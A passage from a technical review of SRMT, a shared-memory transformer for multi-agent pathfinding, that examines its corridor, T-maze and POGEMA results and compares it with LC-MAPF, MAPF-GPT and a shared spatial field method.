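The zeros for MAMBA and QPLEX are weak evidence about communication. MAMBA trained for 200,000 steps, one per cent of SRMT's 20 million. Methods with a world model usually need less experience because they also practise inside the model, but a hundredfold difference is hard to treat as a fair comparison. Both methods also fail under Directional, which a recurrent network with about 6,000 weights and no shared memory solves, so the lack of a shared memory doesn't explain their failure there. A simple network that connects the encoder directly to the output layers, and so acts on the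 current observation alone, can't solve the task even under Directional. This shows that the agents need some record of the past, though not necessarily access to each other's records.

### What an early warning is worth

In the episodes that Sagirova and colleagues analyse, the two agents approach each other and meet face to face. One then backs out while the other follows at a constant distance, until one of them reaches its goal. SRMT could in principle let an agent read in the shared memory that the other has entered the corridor, and wait outside, but the trained agents do not seem to do this.

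The team loses no time if both agents enter the corridor at once and one has to back out. Suppose the corridor has ten cells, with A outside the left end and B outside the right. If B waits, A comes out at the right end after 11 moves, and B can then start. If B enters at the same moment as A, they meet in cells 5 and 6 after five moves. B then backs out for five moves with A close behind, and A again comes out after 11 moves. B has made ten extra moves, but it starts its crossing at the same time as if it had waited.

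An early warning therefore can't improve success or path cost when the agents retreat cleanly, and successful runs of SRMT, RMT and RATE do have almost exactly the same path cost under Directional. Only Moving Negative penalizes the detour more than waiting. In a 30-cell corridor, B would walk 15 cells in and 15 back. Under Moving Negative, this would incur a total penalty of 0.30 before discounting, compared with 0.15 for waiting 30 steps.

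The agents still have to settle which of them backs out. Sharing memory could help with that, but they could also go by their direction of travel. The memoryless transformer succeeds under Directional, which shows that agents can learn some such rule without exchanging information.

### Corridors of up to 1,000 cells

Sagirova and colleagues trained the agents on corridors of at most 30 cells, then tested them on corridors of 5 to 1,000 cells. They set the episode limit to twice the corridor's length plus 100 steps, so that both agents had time to cross one after the other.

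Under Sparse, SRMT kept a CSR of 1.0 up to 400 cells and then dropped to 0.8. RMT stayed at 0.9 at every length, overtaking SRMT on the longest corridors, though SRMT still had the better ISR and path cost. Under Moving Negative, SRMT scored best on all three measures at every length. Under Directional, all the methods kept their scores as the corridor lengthened, and under Directional Negative the memoryless transformer failed beyond 400 cells.

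Some of this transfer is easier than the 33-fold increase in length suggests, because the middle of a 1,000-cell corridor looks the same as the middle of a 30-cell one. An agent that can follow its path, back away from a partner and keep backing up until it is out of the corridor has most of the skills it needs for any length. The longer corridors mainly test whether it keeps doing this for hundreds of steps.

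The fixed allowance of 100 extra steps also makes the test stricter as corridors grow. The second agent needs about $2L$ steps for a corridor of length $L$, plus the time to cross the rooms. If the agents waste one step in twenty, they need about 210 steps at $L = 100$ and have 300. At $L = 1{,}000$, they need about 2,100 and have 2,100, which leaves no steps for crossing the rooms. SRMT's drop may therefore come from slower movement rather than a failure to agree on who goes first.

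The ISR supports this reading. If SRMT's ISR was at least as high as RMT's, it was at least 0.9, while its CSR was 0.8. At most one agent succeeds in a failed episode, so one agent must then have reached its goal in nearly every episode that SRMT failed. A time limit would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that backs out and never tries again. With ten runs, though, the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is about one run.

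### Changing the memory and the history

Sagirova and colleagues also varied how many memory vectors each agent writes and how many past observations it sees. They ran each setting five times with Moving Negative. The standard SRMT agent writes one memory vector and sees eight past observations.

| Memory vectors per agent | CSR | Path cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 167.2 |
| 4 | 0.93 ± 0.14 | 150.5 |
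| 8 | 0.60 ± 0.49 | 206.6 |
| 16 | 0.44 ± 0.46 | 231.9 |

| Past observations | CSR | Path cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 ± 0.43 | 208.6 |
| 8 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 167.2 |
| 16 | 0.56 ± 0.38 | 235.2 |
| 32 | 0.62 ± 0.41 | 209.2 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs, and they are often as large as the differences between settings. The result for one vector is exactly what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, and the result for four vectors fits four perfect runs and one that scored 0.65. The apparent gain from 0.80 to 0.93 may thus come from a single run that learned part of the task instead of none of it. Sagirova and colleagues treat the two results as equal within the noise and keep one vector because attention then takes less computation.

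The decline with larger memories looks more real, but five runs are too few to establish it. The gap between 4 and 16 vectors is 0.49, about twice its standard error. A larger memory gives each agent more input to process. With 16 vectors each, two agents read 32 slots instead of two, and each agent's input list grows from ten entries to 25. Some of the extra difficulty may also come from using settings tuned for the smaller model. The history results show no trend, though the default value does better than the values on either side of it.

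The starting value of the memory may also matter. Sagirova and colleagues conclude this from a comparison involving the original RATE implementation, whose network is almost the same size as RMT's (272,000 weights against 271,000). Comparing two methods doesn't isolate the effect of the starting value as cleanly as changing only that value would.

### The T-maze

A T-maze has a single passage that ends in a left and a right branch. In the SRMT version, one agent has a hint about the correct branch, and the other has to walk to the junction and turn. The agents don't have to settle which of them gives way, so the task tests only whether information gets from one agent to the other.

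Suppose the correct branch is left or right with equal probability, and the moving agent receives nothing from its partner. It turns left with some probability $q$, which can't depend on the hint, so its chance of being right is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

More training, memory or network capacity cannot raise this limit. SRMT succeeded in 90% of episodes and RMT in 40%. RMT's score is below 50%, so wrong guesses can't fully explain its failures. Its moving agent must also fail to reach a branch in some episodes, or favour a branch that happened to be wrong more often in the test.

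SRMT's score is the strongest evidence that agents use the shared memory to communicate. A listener that picks the right one of two equally likely branches 90 per cent of the time must have received at least

$$1 - H(0.1) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

of the one-bit hint, where $H$ is the entropy of a choice with a 10 per cent chance of error. The slots are the only route by which the hint could have reached it.

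The T-maze test rules out an objection that applies to the corridor. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, warns that a drop in performance after a channel is removed proves little, because the channel's extra capacity may have helped the agents learn without carrying any messages. Extra capacity might help an agent learn to back out of a corridor, but it can't supply the information an agent needs to choose the correct turn in the T-maze.

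The T-maze test does not show whether the agent with the hint learned to write it to memory, since an untrained memory head could also have preserved it. A one-bit hint is also easy to communicate. Agents in a corridor 30 cells long would need to share more information, such as which agent is inside and how far it has come.

In the T-maze of *Over-communicate no more* (2022), a speaker that can't move sends messages to a listener that can, and the goal is in one of four corners. Without messages, a listener that picks one corner would find the goal a quarter of the time, which leaves more room for messages to improve the success rate than a choice between two branches would.

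*Oryx* (2025) describes a two-agent T-maze that requires both coordination and memory. In the first step, each agent chooses orange or green, and the two must choose different colours. Each agent then walks to the goal of its chosen colour, which lies at the end of one of the two arms. It sees its own choice only once, at the start of the walk, and has to remember it.

That first choice has the same structure as the XOR game. SRMT's slots can't help with it, because at the first step neither agent has written anything for the other to read. If the views from their two starting squares are the same, the agents can only choose at random, which succeeds half the time. Either shared or private memory could help them remember the colour.

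### Do the memories reflect what the other agent is doing?

In the corridor, Sagirova and colleagues compared the two agents' memory vectors by their cosine distance,

$$d(m_A, m_B) = 1 - \frac{m_A \cdot m_B}{\lVert m_A\rVert\,\lVert m_B\rVert},$$

which fell as the agents approached each other and rose again after one had reached its goal and disappeared from the map.

Agents that share no memory could also produce this correlation, because a shared network tends to write similar vectors for similar surroundings. The rise at the end can be explained just as simply. Once one agent has left, only the other's surroundings keep changing, so the remaining agent's vector moves away from the last one the departed agent wrote.

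Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they record the brain activity of two interacting people at once and find that the signals synchronise. *An embedded and embodied neuroscience of interpersonal synchrony* explains that the synchrony may come from real coupling between the two brains or from independent responses to the same sights, sounds and task.

If the distance between the vectors keeps falling while both agents are in the uniform middle of a long corridor and out of each other's sight, their current views can't be the cause. But if the agents entered at the same moment, the distance could still be falling because both vectors track the number of steps since entry. Episodes in which one agent enters much later than the other would show whether this is the cause.

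Running RMT through the same episodes would be a stronger check. If its private memories also become more similar as agents approach each other, sharing isn't needed to explain the pattern. Sagirova and colleagues plot how RMT memories change over an episode, but they compare memory distance with physical distance only for SRMT.

### Changing the message

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's message depends on what it has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that the message changes another agent's behaviour. Memory distances could at best show positive signalling.

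An agent's messages can carry information about its behaviour without influencing other agents. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each could send a message before acting. In one scenario, an agent's messages predicted its next action but had no effect on the other agent. Lowe and colleagues conclude that such messages can arise as a by-product of the task and the network's architecture. The same could happen in SRMT, because one block of the network feeds both the action head and the memory head. Information that leads an agent to back out may therefore also appear in its memory vector, whether or not the other agent reads it.

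Their remedy is to intervene on the message and measure how the receiver's action probabilities change. They call the measure the causal influence of communication. For a receiver that sees $o$ and may read any of several messages $m$, it averages

$$\sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid o, m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid o, m)}{p(a \mid o)}$$

over many situations. Suppose B stands at the mouth of the corridor, and A's slot is equally likely to come from an episode in which A is inside or one in which A is still in its room. If B enters with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, the sum is 0.53 bits. If B enters with probability 0.5 in both, it is 0, however clearly A's slot shows where A is.

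A test of communication has to keep the situation fixed while changing the message. An older measure, instantaneous coordination, can miss real communication because it compares one agent's messages with the other's actions averaged over all episodes. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a game whose payoffs change at random, in which one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always gives the best reply. The best reply to the same message varies with the payoffs, so the average shows no relationship. In the corridor, the right response to "A is inside" also varies, because B should wait if it is outside and back out if it is inside.

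SRMT's messages are vectors of 16 numbers, so there is no short list of messages to try. Researchers can instead replace A's slot with one recorded in another episode. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models that exchange hidden vectors. The main intervention gives the receiver a message from a different test case while keeping its own prompt, private context and correct answer the same. Three controls separate the content of a message from its side effects:

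- a message of zeros, which removes the content but may also be unlike anything the receiver met in training;
- a random message with the same mean and variance as the real ones, which tests whether any vector of normal size would have the same effect;
- the receiver's own message, fed back through the same route, which tests whether the act of reading changes its behaviour by itself.

The corridor test would use a trained SRMT team, with B's observations and B's own memory held fixed at the mouth of the corridor. A's memory slot would be swapped between episodes where A is inside the corridor and episodes where A is far away. If B's probability of entering follows the swapped slot, B reads A's position from the memory. If the probability changes just as much when random vectors replace the slot, B reacts to the change but does not get A's position from it. If the probability doesn't change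 at all, B has learned to ignore the slot, and the similarity between the agents' memories does not affect how they coordinate.

A second swap would test the finding about distances by keeping A's observations as it walks towards B but filling B's slot with vectors from an episode in which B never left its room. If A's memory still changes in the same way, A's own surroundings explain the change. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues generally for such causal interventions when agents learn their messages, since researchers may otherwise be left comparing vectors and looking for patterns.

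The same method applies to the T-maze. Replacing the slot of the agent that has the hint with one recorded when the hint pointed the other way should make the moving agent turn into the wrong branch. SRMT's success rate should then fall from 0.90 to 0.10 or lower, well below the 0.50 that an agent without any message could reach.

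## Tests with many agents, and the methods it competes with

Each agent in the corridor and the T-maze has only one other memory to read. In a warehouse with 64 robots, a different robot blocks an agent's path every few steps, and most of the other 63 memories are irrelevant at any moment. Sagirova and colleagues tested SRMT with teams of this size on POGEMA, a benchmark of grid maps for pathfinding by agents with limited sight. They used the lifelong version of the task and measured throughput, the number of goals the team reaches per time step.

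### Throughput on unseen maps

SRMT was trained for a billion steps with 64 agents on 40 mazes, each 65 by 65 cells. It was then tested on maps not used in training, including small mazes, grids with random obstacles, 64 by 64 patches of larger maps, and a warehouse with narrow aisles. The results are averages over three training runs.

SRMT had higher throughput than MAMBA and QPLEX on every kind of map except the warehouse, where SRMT and MAMBA both reached 1.51 goals per step. MAMBA's failure in the two-agent corridor therefore did not predict how well it would perform in narrow aisles. A second version of SRMT, trained on a mixture of 64 and 128 agents for 400 million steps, did about as well on new maps as the original.

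Changing the path planner made a clearer difference in the warehouse. By default, each SRMT agent plans the shortest path to its goal and ignores traffic. If the shortest paths of 20 agents run through the same aisle, all 20 enter it, even if a parallel aisle is only two cells longer. Sagirova and colleagues therefore trained a third version for 600 million steps with a planner that spreads paths evenly over the map, taken from the Follower method. Follower's agents do not communicate, and each one plans its own path and follows it with a learned policy.

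With this planner, SRMT had higher throughput in the warehouse than MAMBA and RHCR (Rolling-Horizon Collision Resolution), but it did not beat Follower itself. RHCR is a central planner that needs no training. It computes paths for all the robots, resolves collisions only within a limited window, and replans at fixed intervals, for example resolving collisions for the next ten steps and replanning every five. It uses every robot's position and goal, while an SRMT agent sees 11 by 11 cells and reads its teammates' memories.

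### What the cooperation and congestion scores measure

POGEMA also gives each method six scores. RHCR reached nearly 100 per cent on four of them, including cooperation and throughput on small maps, but did worse on scalability, which measures how running time grows with the number of agents.

The cooperation score is a method's throughput on hand-made puzzle maps of 5 by 5 cells, divided by that of the best classical planners. Agents can't solve these maps unless some give way to others. SRMT scored below RHCR and above the other decentralised methods except MATS-LP, whose agents search through possible future moves before each step. MATS-LP has 161,000 weights and SRMT has 17 million, so looking ahead appears to help more on these puzzles than a large network with a shared memory.

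The puzzles are also too small to test whether agents can tell one another about things the others can't see. Each agent's 11 by 11 window reaches five cells in every direction, and no two cells on a 5 by 5 map are more than four rows or columns apart, so every agent sees all the walls, teammates and goals. The memory could still help an agent work out which goal belongs to which teammate, or who intends to move first.

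The congestion score compares how crowded the agents' surroundings are with how crowded the warehouse is as a whole. For example, if 100 agents share 1,000 free cells, the overall density is 10 agents per 100 free cells. If the average agent sees 20 agents per 100 free cells around it, its surroundings are twice as crowded as the warehouse. SRMT with Follower's planner had the best congestion score of all the methods, and MAMBA scored slightly better than SRMT without that planner.

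A team of robots that spread out evenly and then stood still would score well on congestion but have a throughput of zero. This difference between the two measures may explain how SRMT with Follower's planner led on congestion without leading Follower on throughput.

### Whether the gains come from sharing

None of the POGEMA results isolates the effect of sharing, because Sagirova and colleagues did not run RMT, the version of SRMT with private memories, on these maps. They ran three other methods with private memories, RATE, ATM and the Relational Recurrent Neural Network (RRNN), but these differ from SRMT in more than sharing. RATE, for example, has about as many weights as SRMT but uses a separate module to update its memory. If SRMT does better than RATE, the cause could be the shared memory, the difference in how memory is updated or the way each network trains.

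Training RMT on the mazes would have taken a month, with three runs of ten days each. Applying the slot swap proposed for the corridor to the trained SRMT network would be quicker, since it needs no further training. If throughput in the warehouse stayed at 1.51 after the swap, the agents would not be using what their teammates wrote.

The closest existing comparison is between Follower, whose agents share nothing, and SRMT with Follower's planner, trained the same way. SRMT did not outperform Follower in a crowded warehouse, as it should have if reading 63 other memories helped much there. But the networks differ in design and size (17 million weights for SRMT, 5 million for Follower), and SRMT's larger network may have needed more than 600 million training steps to show a benefit. The result is weak evidence that sharing adds little when the planner already spreads out the traffic.

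### StarCraft battles and power grids

Sagirova and colleagues also trained SRMT on four combat scenarios from the computer game StarCraft, in which each agent controls one unit. For two of these scenarios, they report a score for MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO whose critic receives information about the whole battle during training. SRMT scored 0.89 and 0.90 on these two, and MAPPO 0.87 and 0.88, with three training runs per method.

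On 5m_vs_6m, in which five marines fight six, the standard deviation was 0.04 for SRMT and 0.01 for MAPPO. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04^2 + 0.01^2}{3}} \approx 0.024,$$

which is larger than the difference of 0.02. The two methods are therefore level as far as these runs can show. For the other two scenarios, there is no MAPPO score to compare with.

In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later used the same kind of memory to coordinate three microgrids, which are local electricity networks with their own solar panels, gas turbine, battery and consumers. Their equations closely match SRMT's, although they do not cite it. As written, however, the equations omit SRMT's step of adding the agent's own input back after cross-attention. Unless the code includes this step,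 an agent's current demand can affect its action only through the attention weights.

Sharing information is useful to the microgrids because together they can buy at most 900 kW from the main grid, but each agent observes only its own demand, solar output, turbine and battery. If each needs 350 kW at once, they exceed the limit by 150 kW and have to cut off some consumers. A turbine can raise its output by only 100 kW per hour, so it takes three hours to reach its 300 kW maximum from zero. An agent that learns early that its neighbours are running short has time to start its turbine or charge its battery.

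Zhang and colleagues simulated one week in hourly steps and compared four methods. The full method, RRL-SM, combines the shared memory with a critic that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. R-MAPPO has this critic but no shared memory, and MAPPO and QMIX have neither. The risk column gives the expected amount of electricity cut off in the worst ten per cent of cases.

| Method | Cost (CNY) | Risk (kWh) |
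|---|---|---|
| RRL-SM | 176,677 | 72.74 |
| R-MAPPO | 178,235 | 68.93 |
| MAPPO | 173,537 | 470.51 |
| QMIX | 174,817 | 687.17 |

RRL-SM's headline result is an 84.5 per cent cut in risk compared with MAPPO. R-MAPPO cuts risk by 85.3 per cent without shared memory, so the reduction comes from the critic. Adding the memory lowers the cost by 0.9 per cent and raises the risk by 3.8 kWh.

Accepting more risk does not by itself explain the small saving. When Zhang and colleagues made RRL-SM less cautious, it saved 724 CNY but its risk rose by 90 kWh, whereas adding the memory saved 1,558 CNY. But they give only one figure for each method, with no spread between training runs, so a difference of 0.9 per cent could be noise. They also did not test a version with private memories. The memory module gives each agent both a record of its own past and access to its neighbours' memories, so either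 could account for the saving.

### Imitating a planner, with and without messages

SRMT learns by trial and error, whereas MAPF-GPT learns by copying a central planner. MAPF-GPT is a transformer trained on about a billion examples, each pairing what one agent observed with the move the planner chose for it. It uses no reinforcement learning, and its agents exchange no messages.

An agent that copies a planner in this way can't reproduce decisions that depend on things it doesn't see. Suppose agent A stands at the mouth of a long corridor and sees two empty cells. The planner sends it in when the corridor is clear and holds it back when another robot is coming, which happens in 30 per cent of the examples. A's observation is the same in both cases. If $p$ is the probability that it goes, its average training loss is

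$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The agent therefore learns to go 70 per cent of the time, whether or not a robot is coming. More examples can't improve on this, but a message from the other robot could.

*Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, May 2026) introduced LC-MAPF, a model that adds such messages. Two of SRMT's three developers, Sagirova and Kuratov, worked on it. It also learns by copying a central planner, from about 750 million pairs of observations and moves.

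An LC-MAPF agent compresses its observation and then exchanges messages with the agents within five cells of it. It receives up to 13 messages per round, including its own, because only agents in the 12 nearest cells can collide with it in the next step. In each round, it combines the messages with its compressed observation and writes a new message of 96 numbers. After four rounds, it picks a move.

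All agents start with the same message, so the first round gives them no information about what their neighbours have seen. The other three rounds carry

$$3 \times 12 \times 96 \times 4 = 13{,}824 \text{ bytes}$$

to each agent per step at 32-bit precision, however large the team is. An SRMT agent receives about nine times as much in a team of 64 and about 150 times as much in a team of 1,024.

The two designs also differ in how far and how fast information travels. In LC-MAPF, a message can pass from neighbour to neighbour three times within one step, so before an agent moves, it can learn about something seen by an agent up to 15 rows or columns away, provided agents in between relay it. An SRMT agent can read the memory of a teammate anywhere on the map, but that memory is always at least one step old.

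Each training example for LC-MAPF contains the observations of all the agents, and training backpropagates the error in one agent's move through the messages that the agent received. A sender therefore learns to write what its neighbours need to act correctly, although Vyaltsev and colleagues set no target for the messages themselves. The published equations for SRMT leave open whether its training also backpropagates errors between agents.

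### How much the messages matter

On the mazes, random grids, warehouse and city maps of POGEMA, LC-MAPF solved at least as many problems as every other learned method in the comparison. It has about 3 million weights, while the MAPF-GPT model in the comparison has 85 million. LC-MAPF's paths were not consistently shorter, however. On mazes, MAPF-GPT's median path length was 1.24 times that of a central planner, and LC-MAPF's was 1.30 times. In the warehouse, HMAGAT solved almost as many problems as LC-MAPF with slightly shorter paths.

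Vyaltsev and colleagues tested the communication by varying the number of rounds in the warehouse. All the columns below come from one network, trained with four rounds. The first four rows give the share of problems in which every agent reached its goal.

| Agents | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
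| 128 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 192 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Collisions with 192 agents | 5,330 | 3,557 | 2,039 | 1,175 | 1,225 |

Larger teams need more rounds, up to the four used in training. Extra rounds don't help, since collisions among 192 agents rise to 1,423 with five rounds and never drop below the four-round count.

The zero results for one round exaggerate the value of communication. A network stopped after one round has to choose a move from a message it has only begun to refine, which never happened in training. MAPF-GPT, which was trained without messages, still solves many problems. To measure what each round contributes, Vyaltsev and colleagues would have to train separate networks with one, two and three rounds.

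Another test limited how many agents each one could receive messages from. With 64 agents in a maze, LC-MAPF solved 87 per cent of problems with the full 13 messages, 58 per cent with four, and 6 per cent when each agent received only its own message. The same reservation applies, since the network was trained with up to 13 messages.

Another test replaced messages at random with noise. With half of the messages replaced, teams of up to 32 agents still solved every problem on random grids, although with 32 agents the collisions rose from 18 to 81 per problem. With 64 agents, success fell from 98 to 77 per cent. This is better evidence that agents use the content of the messages, because the number of rounds and neighbours stayed the same. Some of the drop may still come from the noise misleading the agents, rather than from the missing information.

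Communication has a less clear advantage when a central program prevents collisions. POGEMA normally makes agents wait if their moves would collide. Vyaltsev and colleagues also tried a central procedure that uses each agent's preferred moves to choose a set without collisions. With this procedure, MAPF-GPT solved more problems on random grids than any other method, including LC-MAPF, so resolving conflicts centrally can partly replace messages.

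LC-MAPF also ran with up to 5,000 agents on maps of 256 by 256 cells. It solved the problem with 5,000 agents when obstacles covered up to 20 per cent of the map. At 30 per cent, it succeeded with 1,000 agents but failed with 2,000 or more. Its time per step grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, from 0.12 seconds with 1,000 to 0.65 seconds with 5,000. SRMT took about ten seconds per step with 1,024 agents, but much of that may be due to its implementation rather than its design.

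Three small robots used the unchanged LC-MAPF network to cross a real maze. They shared their positions under a central control system and waited for one another to finish turning before they moved. The trial shows that the learned moves work on physical robots, but not how well the robots would work without central coordination.

### One field for the whole map

In SRMT and LC-MAPF, every agent runs its own copy of the network. Neighboring agents see almost the same walls and traffic, so their networks repeat much of the same work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, Choe (2026) removes the repetition by running one network over the whole map. At each step, the network computes a shared field that gives every cell a score for waiting there and for moving in each direction.

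The policy then goes through three stages:

- It computes a preferred route for each agent from the distances to the agent's goal, without considering traffic.
- It adjusts the probabilities of the agent's next moves by adding up the field's scores along possible routes of four steps.
- It lowers the probability of moving into cells that too many agents want.

The network has about 40,000 weights. It learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the total number of goals the team completes, so it can learn to hold one robot back if that lets two others through. An SRMT agent gets no reward for holding back to let others through.

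Because the network processes the map, its running time depends on the map's area, not the number of agents. With 10,000 agents on six large maps, the whole policy took between 5.8 and 8.7 milliseconds per step. The table shows throughput on three of these maps. WPPL is a planner that keeps improving its paths until its time budget runs out.

| Method | Warehouse | Berlin street map | Random, 20% obstacles |
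|---|---|---|---|
| Shared spatial field | 42.31 | 32.99 | 47.52 |
| WPPL | 42.79 | 19.86 | 34.28 |
| Follower | 8.52 | 8.78 | 26.53 |

WPPL took 1.8 seconds per step in the warehouse, over 200 times as long as the field policy, and its throughput was about one per cent higher. On small random maps, Choe found that the field policy reached 95 to 99 per cent of RHCR's throughput. With 600 agents on a map of 64 by 64 cells, RHCR repeatedly hit its ten-second limit per planning call and reached only 0.89 goals per step, against 9.78 for the field policy.

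The field also helps with narrow passages like the corridor. Choe trained versions that look one step and four steps ahead and ran them with 400 agents in a warehouse. Agents looking one step ahead entered a passage from both ends, met in the middle and turned back, while those looking four steps ahead moved through the same passage almost entirely one way. Turn-backs fell from 12.3 to 7.1 per cent of all exits from passages, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17. According to Choe, looking further ahead helps agents form a temporary one-way rule. The direction can change with the traffic, so the rule is more flexible than one that permanently favours agents from the left.

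Removing the field from the trained policy cuts throughput in the warehouse from 42.31 to 0.28. As with LC-MAPF's missing rounds, this drop overstates the field's contribution, because the rest of the policy was trained with the field and could not adapt to its absence.

The shared field differs from SRMT's memory slots because agents read it indirectly and never write to it, and the network recomputes it at every step. The policy is centralised, so each robot would have to report its position, goals and last move to one computer, which would send back its next move. That takes far less communication than SRMT's 512 numbers per agent, but every robot depends on the one computer. In an SRMT team, a robot that loses its connection can still choose a move from its own observations.

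### Which methods have been compared directly

Sagirova and colleagues compared SRMT directly with MAMBA, QPLEX, Follower, MATS-LP and RHCR on the same maps. Vyaltsev and colleagues cite SRMT but do not use it as a baseline for LC-MAPF, and Choe does not include either method.

| Method | What agents share while acting | Who chooses the moves | Task | Tested with SRMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMBA | Messages | Each agent | Lifelong | Yes |
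| Follower | Nothing | Each agent | Lifelong | Yes |
| RHCR | A joint plan | Central planner | Lifelong | Yes |
| MAPF-GPT | Nothing | Each agent | One-shot | No |
| LC-MAPF | Messages among neighbours | Each agent | One-shot | No |
| Shared spatial field | Scores for every cell | Central policy | Lifelong | No |

The scores of SRMT and LC-MAPF can't be converted into each other, although both come from POGEMA. LC-MAPF is tested on a one-shot task, in which each agent has one goal and a run succeeds only if every agent reaches its own. If one robot out of 64 gets stuck in a corner where it blocks nobody, the whole run scores zero. In the lifelong task used to test SRMT, the other 63 would keep working and the team would lose about 1.6 per cent of its throughput. The two papers also have no baseline in common, so the methods can't be compared indirectly.

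Follower and RHCR appear in both Sagirova and colleagues' tests and Choe's, but these shared baselines help little in predicting how SRMT would perform with 10,000 agents. Follower's low scores at that size come from a network trained with 128 or 256 agents. Testing SRMT at that size would require 10,000 memory slots, and each agent would receive about 20 MB at every step.

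## Conditions under which shared memory fails

In the tests of SRMT, every agent could read a complete memory, one step old, written by copies of its own network. Real teams won't always have such a memory, and some problems arise even when they do. Sagirova and colleagues tested few of these problems, so most of the evidence below comes from other kinds of learned teams. Some of the failures are inferred only from SRMT's equations.

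### Agents with nothing to tell them apart

Two SRMT agents with the same memory vector and identical observations write identical slots, so neither can learn anything from the other's slot until their randomly sampled moves put them in different surroundings. Communication therefore can't assign roles to agents that have seen and done the same things, although Sagirova and colleagues write that identical agents must coordinate "purely through emergent communication and implicit role assignment".

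Patil and colleagues cite a 1980 proof by Angluin that identical processors without names can't break such a tie by any deterministic rule. They then extend the XOR game to $n$ agents that must all choose different actions. If each agent shares $k$ random bits, the best possible success rate is the probability that all $n$ bit strings differ:

$$\frac{2^k(2^k-1)\cdots(2^k-n+1)}{2^{nk}}.$$

Ten bits almost always suffice for two agents, but 64 agents succeed 13 per cent of the time with ten bits and 97 per cent of the time with 16.

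SRMT agents could write random numbers to their slots, but they would read each other's numbers one step late. Patil and colleagues draw new numbers at every step and assume that they arrive within the same step. In SRMT, each agent would know its own number from step $t$ but its partner's from step $t-1$. If each compared its new number with its partner's old one, both would come out higher a quarter of the time and both lower another quarter, so they would fail half the time. They would have to compare the numbers in the two slots, which come from the same step. Training may also fail to find such a rule. In the extended game, Patil and colleagues' method did not learn to coordinate five agents, even with extra reward signals.

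Agents can also lose differences they started with, which *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (October 2026) calls action collapse. Three simulated agents had to spread out over three landmarks. One transformer read all their observations and chose a move for each, with learned vectors marking each agent's identity and place in the list. Shuffling the list changed about half of the preferred moves, although nothing in the simulated world had changed. To correct this, a penalty was added in training for outputs that depend on the order. But agents that all make the same move incur no penalty, because shuffling identical outputs has no effect.

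| Weight of the penalty | Moves changed by shuffling | Steps on which all agents chose the same move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19% | −34.7 ± 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 74% | −41.8 ± 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 88% | −34.1 ± 17.1 |

These are averages over three training runs. With four agents and a single run per setting, a weight of 0.01 was enough to make every agent choose the same move at every step. That team had the best return of the six tested (−28.0), but another team that had collapsed just as completely had the worst (−82.0), so return alone doesn't reveal collapse.

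The experiment shows that agents can end up behaving alike even when each has access to the whole team's observations. It doesn't show that SRMT collapses, because the penalty caused the collapse and SRMT is trained without one. Sagirova and colleagues don't report how often their agents choose the same move, though this would be easy to measure.

### Late, corrupted and missing vectors

Sagirova and colleagues do not report testing what happens when memory vectors arrive late, damaged or not at all. Pesce and Montana did test corruption in MD-MADDPG, whose agents take turns rewriting one common vector. After training, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the memory. New content lies between −1 and 1, so the noise was about as large as the content. The last column shows MADDPG, whose agents share nothing while acting.

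| Task | Reward with intact memory | Reward with noisy memory | Reward without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the landmarks | −2.27 | −2.28 | −2.30 |
| The same, with limited sight | −2.68 | −2.68 | −2.62 |
| Reach them at the same moment | 93 | 187 | 76 |
| Reach them one after the other | 130 | 125 | 126 |
| Reach them, then swap | 130 | 125 | 126 |
| Waterworld | 504 | 24 | 262 |

In Waterworld, where the memory had helped most, the noise made the team perform far worse than agents that had never shared anything. The agents had learned to rely on the memory and had no other strategy. On four of the other tasks, the noise hardly changed the reward, as one would expect where sharing had helped little.

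The remaining result contradicts Pesce and Montana's summary that corrupting the memory generally worsens performance. When agents had to reach the landmarks at the same time, noise doubled their reward, although they occupied landmarks at different times far more often (103 times instead of 18). Removing part of the read gate had a similar effect on that task, so the agents were probably using the memory badly even without noise.

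A correct warning is less useful if it arrives late. When two SRMT agents enter a ten-cell corridor together, each can read about the other only three steps before they would see each other, so three extra steps of network delay would remove the advantage. In a 30-cell corridor, they would see each other ten steps later than in the shorter one, so sharing would still help with up to 12 extra steps of delay.

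In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained eight communication methods with random delays of one to five steps. In a StarCraft battle where a scout and ten attackers face a single enemy, the win rate of TGCNet, the strongest existing method on that map, fell from 66 to 45 per cent as the delays grew longer. The win rate of their own method fell from 92 to 73 per cent.

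On a navigation task, TGCNet scored −2.08 when it trained and tested on mild message delays, −2.65 when it trained on mild delays and tested on severe ones, and −2.56 when it trained and tested on severe delays. Most of the loss therefore came from the messages arriving later, and only a little from the agents not having trained on long delays.

Late information matters only if it changes what the reader does. Gao and colleagues measure this as the gap between the reader's action probabilities with a timely message and with a late one:

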